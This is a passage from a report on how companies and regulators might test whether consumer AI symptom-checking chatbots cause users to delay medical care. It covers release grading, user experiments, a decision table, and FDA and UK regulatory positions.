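No published study appears to have both graded several AI systems and compared how long their users waited for care. In the Fitbit study by Breda and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy differed between versions of the chatbot, but the researchers didn't compare how soon people saw a doctor. The German vignette trial covered only imagined decisions and included only two systems, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

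A company could collect the missing data from its own releases. At each launch, it could keep a random share of users on the previous version for a few weeks, provided that version has no known dangerous fault. It would grade both versions and compare how long the people who needed care waited. Each release would give the changes in under-triage and delay. If a stayed at 0.8 and b at 0.3, every 10-point fall in under-triage would reduce delay by 5 points. After ten or twenty releases, the company could check whether the results followed such a line.

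If changes in graded under-triage from one release to the next predicted changes in how long users delay seeking care, a company could rely more on grading and run fewer trials. If delay changed for reasons unrelated to under-triage, good grades would be poor evidence of safety. But most releases will probably change under-triage by only a few points, so the differences in delay will be small and hard to measure even for a company with very many users.

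### A combined procedure

Until such data exist, evaluators need both accuracy grading and behavioral outcomes. A sensible procedure is to grade every release, run a user experiment before each major change, and track users' behavior continuously.

The experiments and follow-up data can also help set the pass mark for grading. Suppose the best estimates are 0.6 to 0.9 for a, 0.2 to 0.35 for b, and 40% for delay without the AI. The break-even under-triage rate could then be anywhere from 9% to 50%, and a cautious company would use 9%. If it tested a model on 100 different emergencies, the model could miss at most three, because the 95% confidence interval extends to about 8.5% with three misses and about 9.9% with four. Better data on behavior would narrow the range and might justify a different pass mark. The 9% limit protects only against net harm from delay, so the company would also have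 to check needless visits against the agreed harm ratio.

The company should decide in advance how it will respond to each result, for example as follows.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Grading, at every release | Under-triage could exceed the pass mark, or is clearly worse for any one condition | Block the release and fix the fault |
| Grading, at every release | The model passes, but its wording, length or questions have changed a lot | Run a user experiment before release |
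| User experiment, at major changes | The AI holds back clearly more people than a web search does | Block the release and rewrite how it presents advice |
| User experiment, at major changes | The study is too small to rule out a serious increase | Enlarge the study before release |
| Monitoring, continuously | People who need care wait longer than the comparison group by more than a preset margin | Return to the previous version, or restrict symptom advice if that version has the same problem |
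| Monitoring, continuously | Someone dies or is seriously harmed after reading advice to wait | Have clinicians review the answer within days and add similar cases to the test set |

Major changes include a new underlying model, a redesign of the answers and a launch in a country with a different health system. Smaller changes still need grading, because a new instruction to be brief could make the model omit a warning. Companies that build products on another firm's model should also repeat the grading on a schedule, since that firm may update it without telling them.

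Accuracy grades and behavioral outcomes will sometimes disagree. If the answers get good grades but people still wait too long to seek care, the company should ask users what they read and whether they could get an appointment. If the answers get bad grades but nobody seems to delay, the company should still fix them, because the monitoring may have missed people who stayed home. Bad grades should therefore be enough to stop a release, but declaring a product safe should require more than good grades.

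### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. Its rules exempt certain decision-support programs, but only if the user is a health professional (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). A separate category covers wellness products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claims about diagnosing or treating disease (Danzis and Dworkin, *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, 2026). A chatbot that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to the hospital doesn't fit comfortably in either group.

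That doesn't settle whether the FDA treats such a chatbot as a device. The agency published a discussion paper about generative AI in August 2026, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify which functions count as devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. So no FDA rule appears to require the maker of a general consumer chatbot to measure whether its answers delay care.

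The FDA's paper does raise the right problems. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether products for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer, and recognizes that both too little and too much urgency can be unsafe. It is considering a two-part evaluation in which companies would test a product on standard cases, then confirm the results in a clinical setting. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the clinical step is included partly because standard tests may miss how users interact with a product.

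However, most of the proposed ways to confirm the results couldn't detect a delay in seeking care. Companies could test the product on past patients' messages, ask clinicians to judge its answers, or run it alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. These methods would give a better estimate of u but no information about a or b. A study that follows real users could provide that information, but the FDA says such a study may not always be necessary.

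The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. This makes sense for products that change every few months, but only if the monitoring covers users' behavior. The FDA's discussion paper mainly suggests repeated testing, clinicians' reviews of samples, and checks for declining performance, which could all amount to more grading. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant in the past to accept more uncertainty in return for monitoring, but MedTech Dive reports that a pilot program called TEMPO lets some companies sell products without prior authorization while collecting real-world data. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

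In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In September 2026 an independent commission proposed a framework for AI in healthcare, and in October the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Accepting the recommendations doesn't change the law, so companies still have to follow the existing device rules.

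The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its evidence standards can influence what the NHS buys, but NICE doesn't license products for sale, so the standards don't determine which chatbots people can use on their phones.
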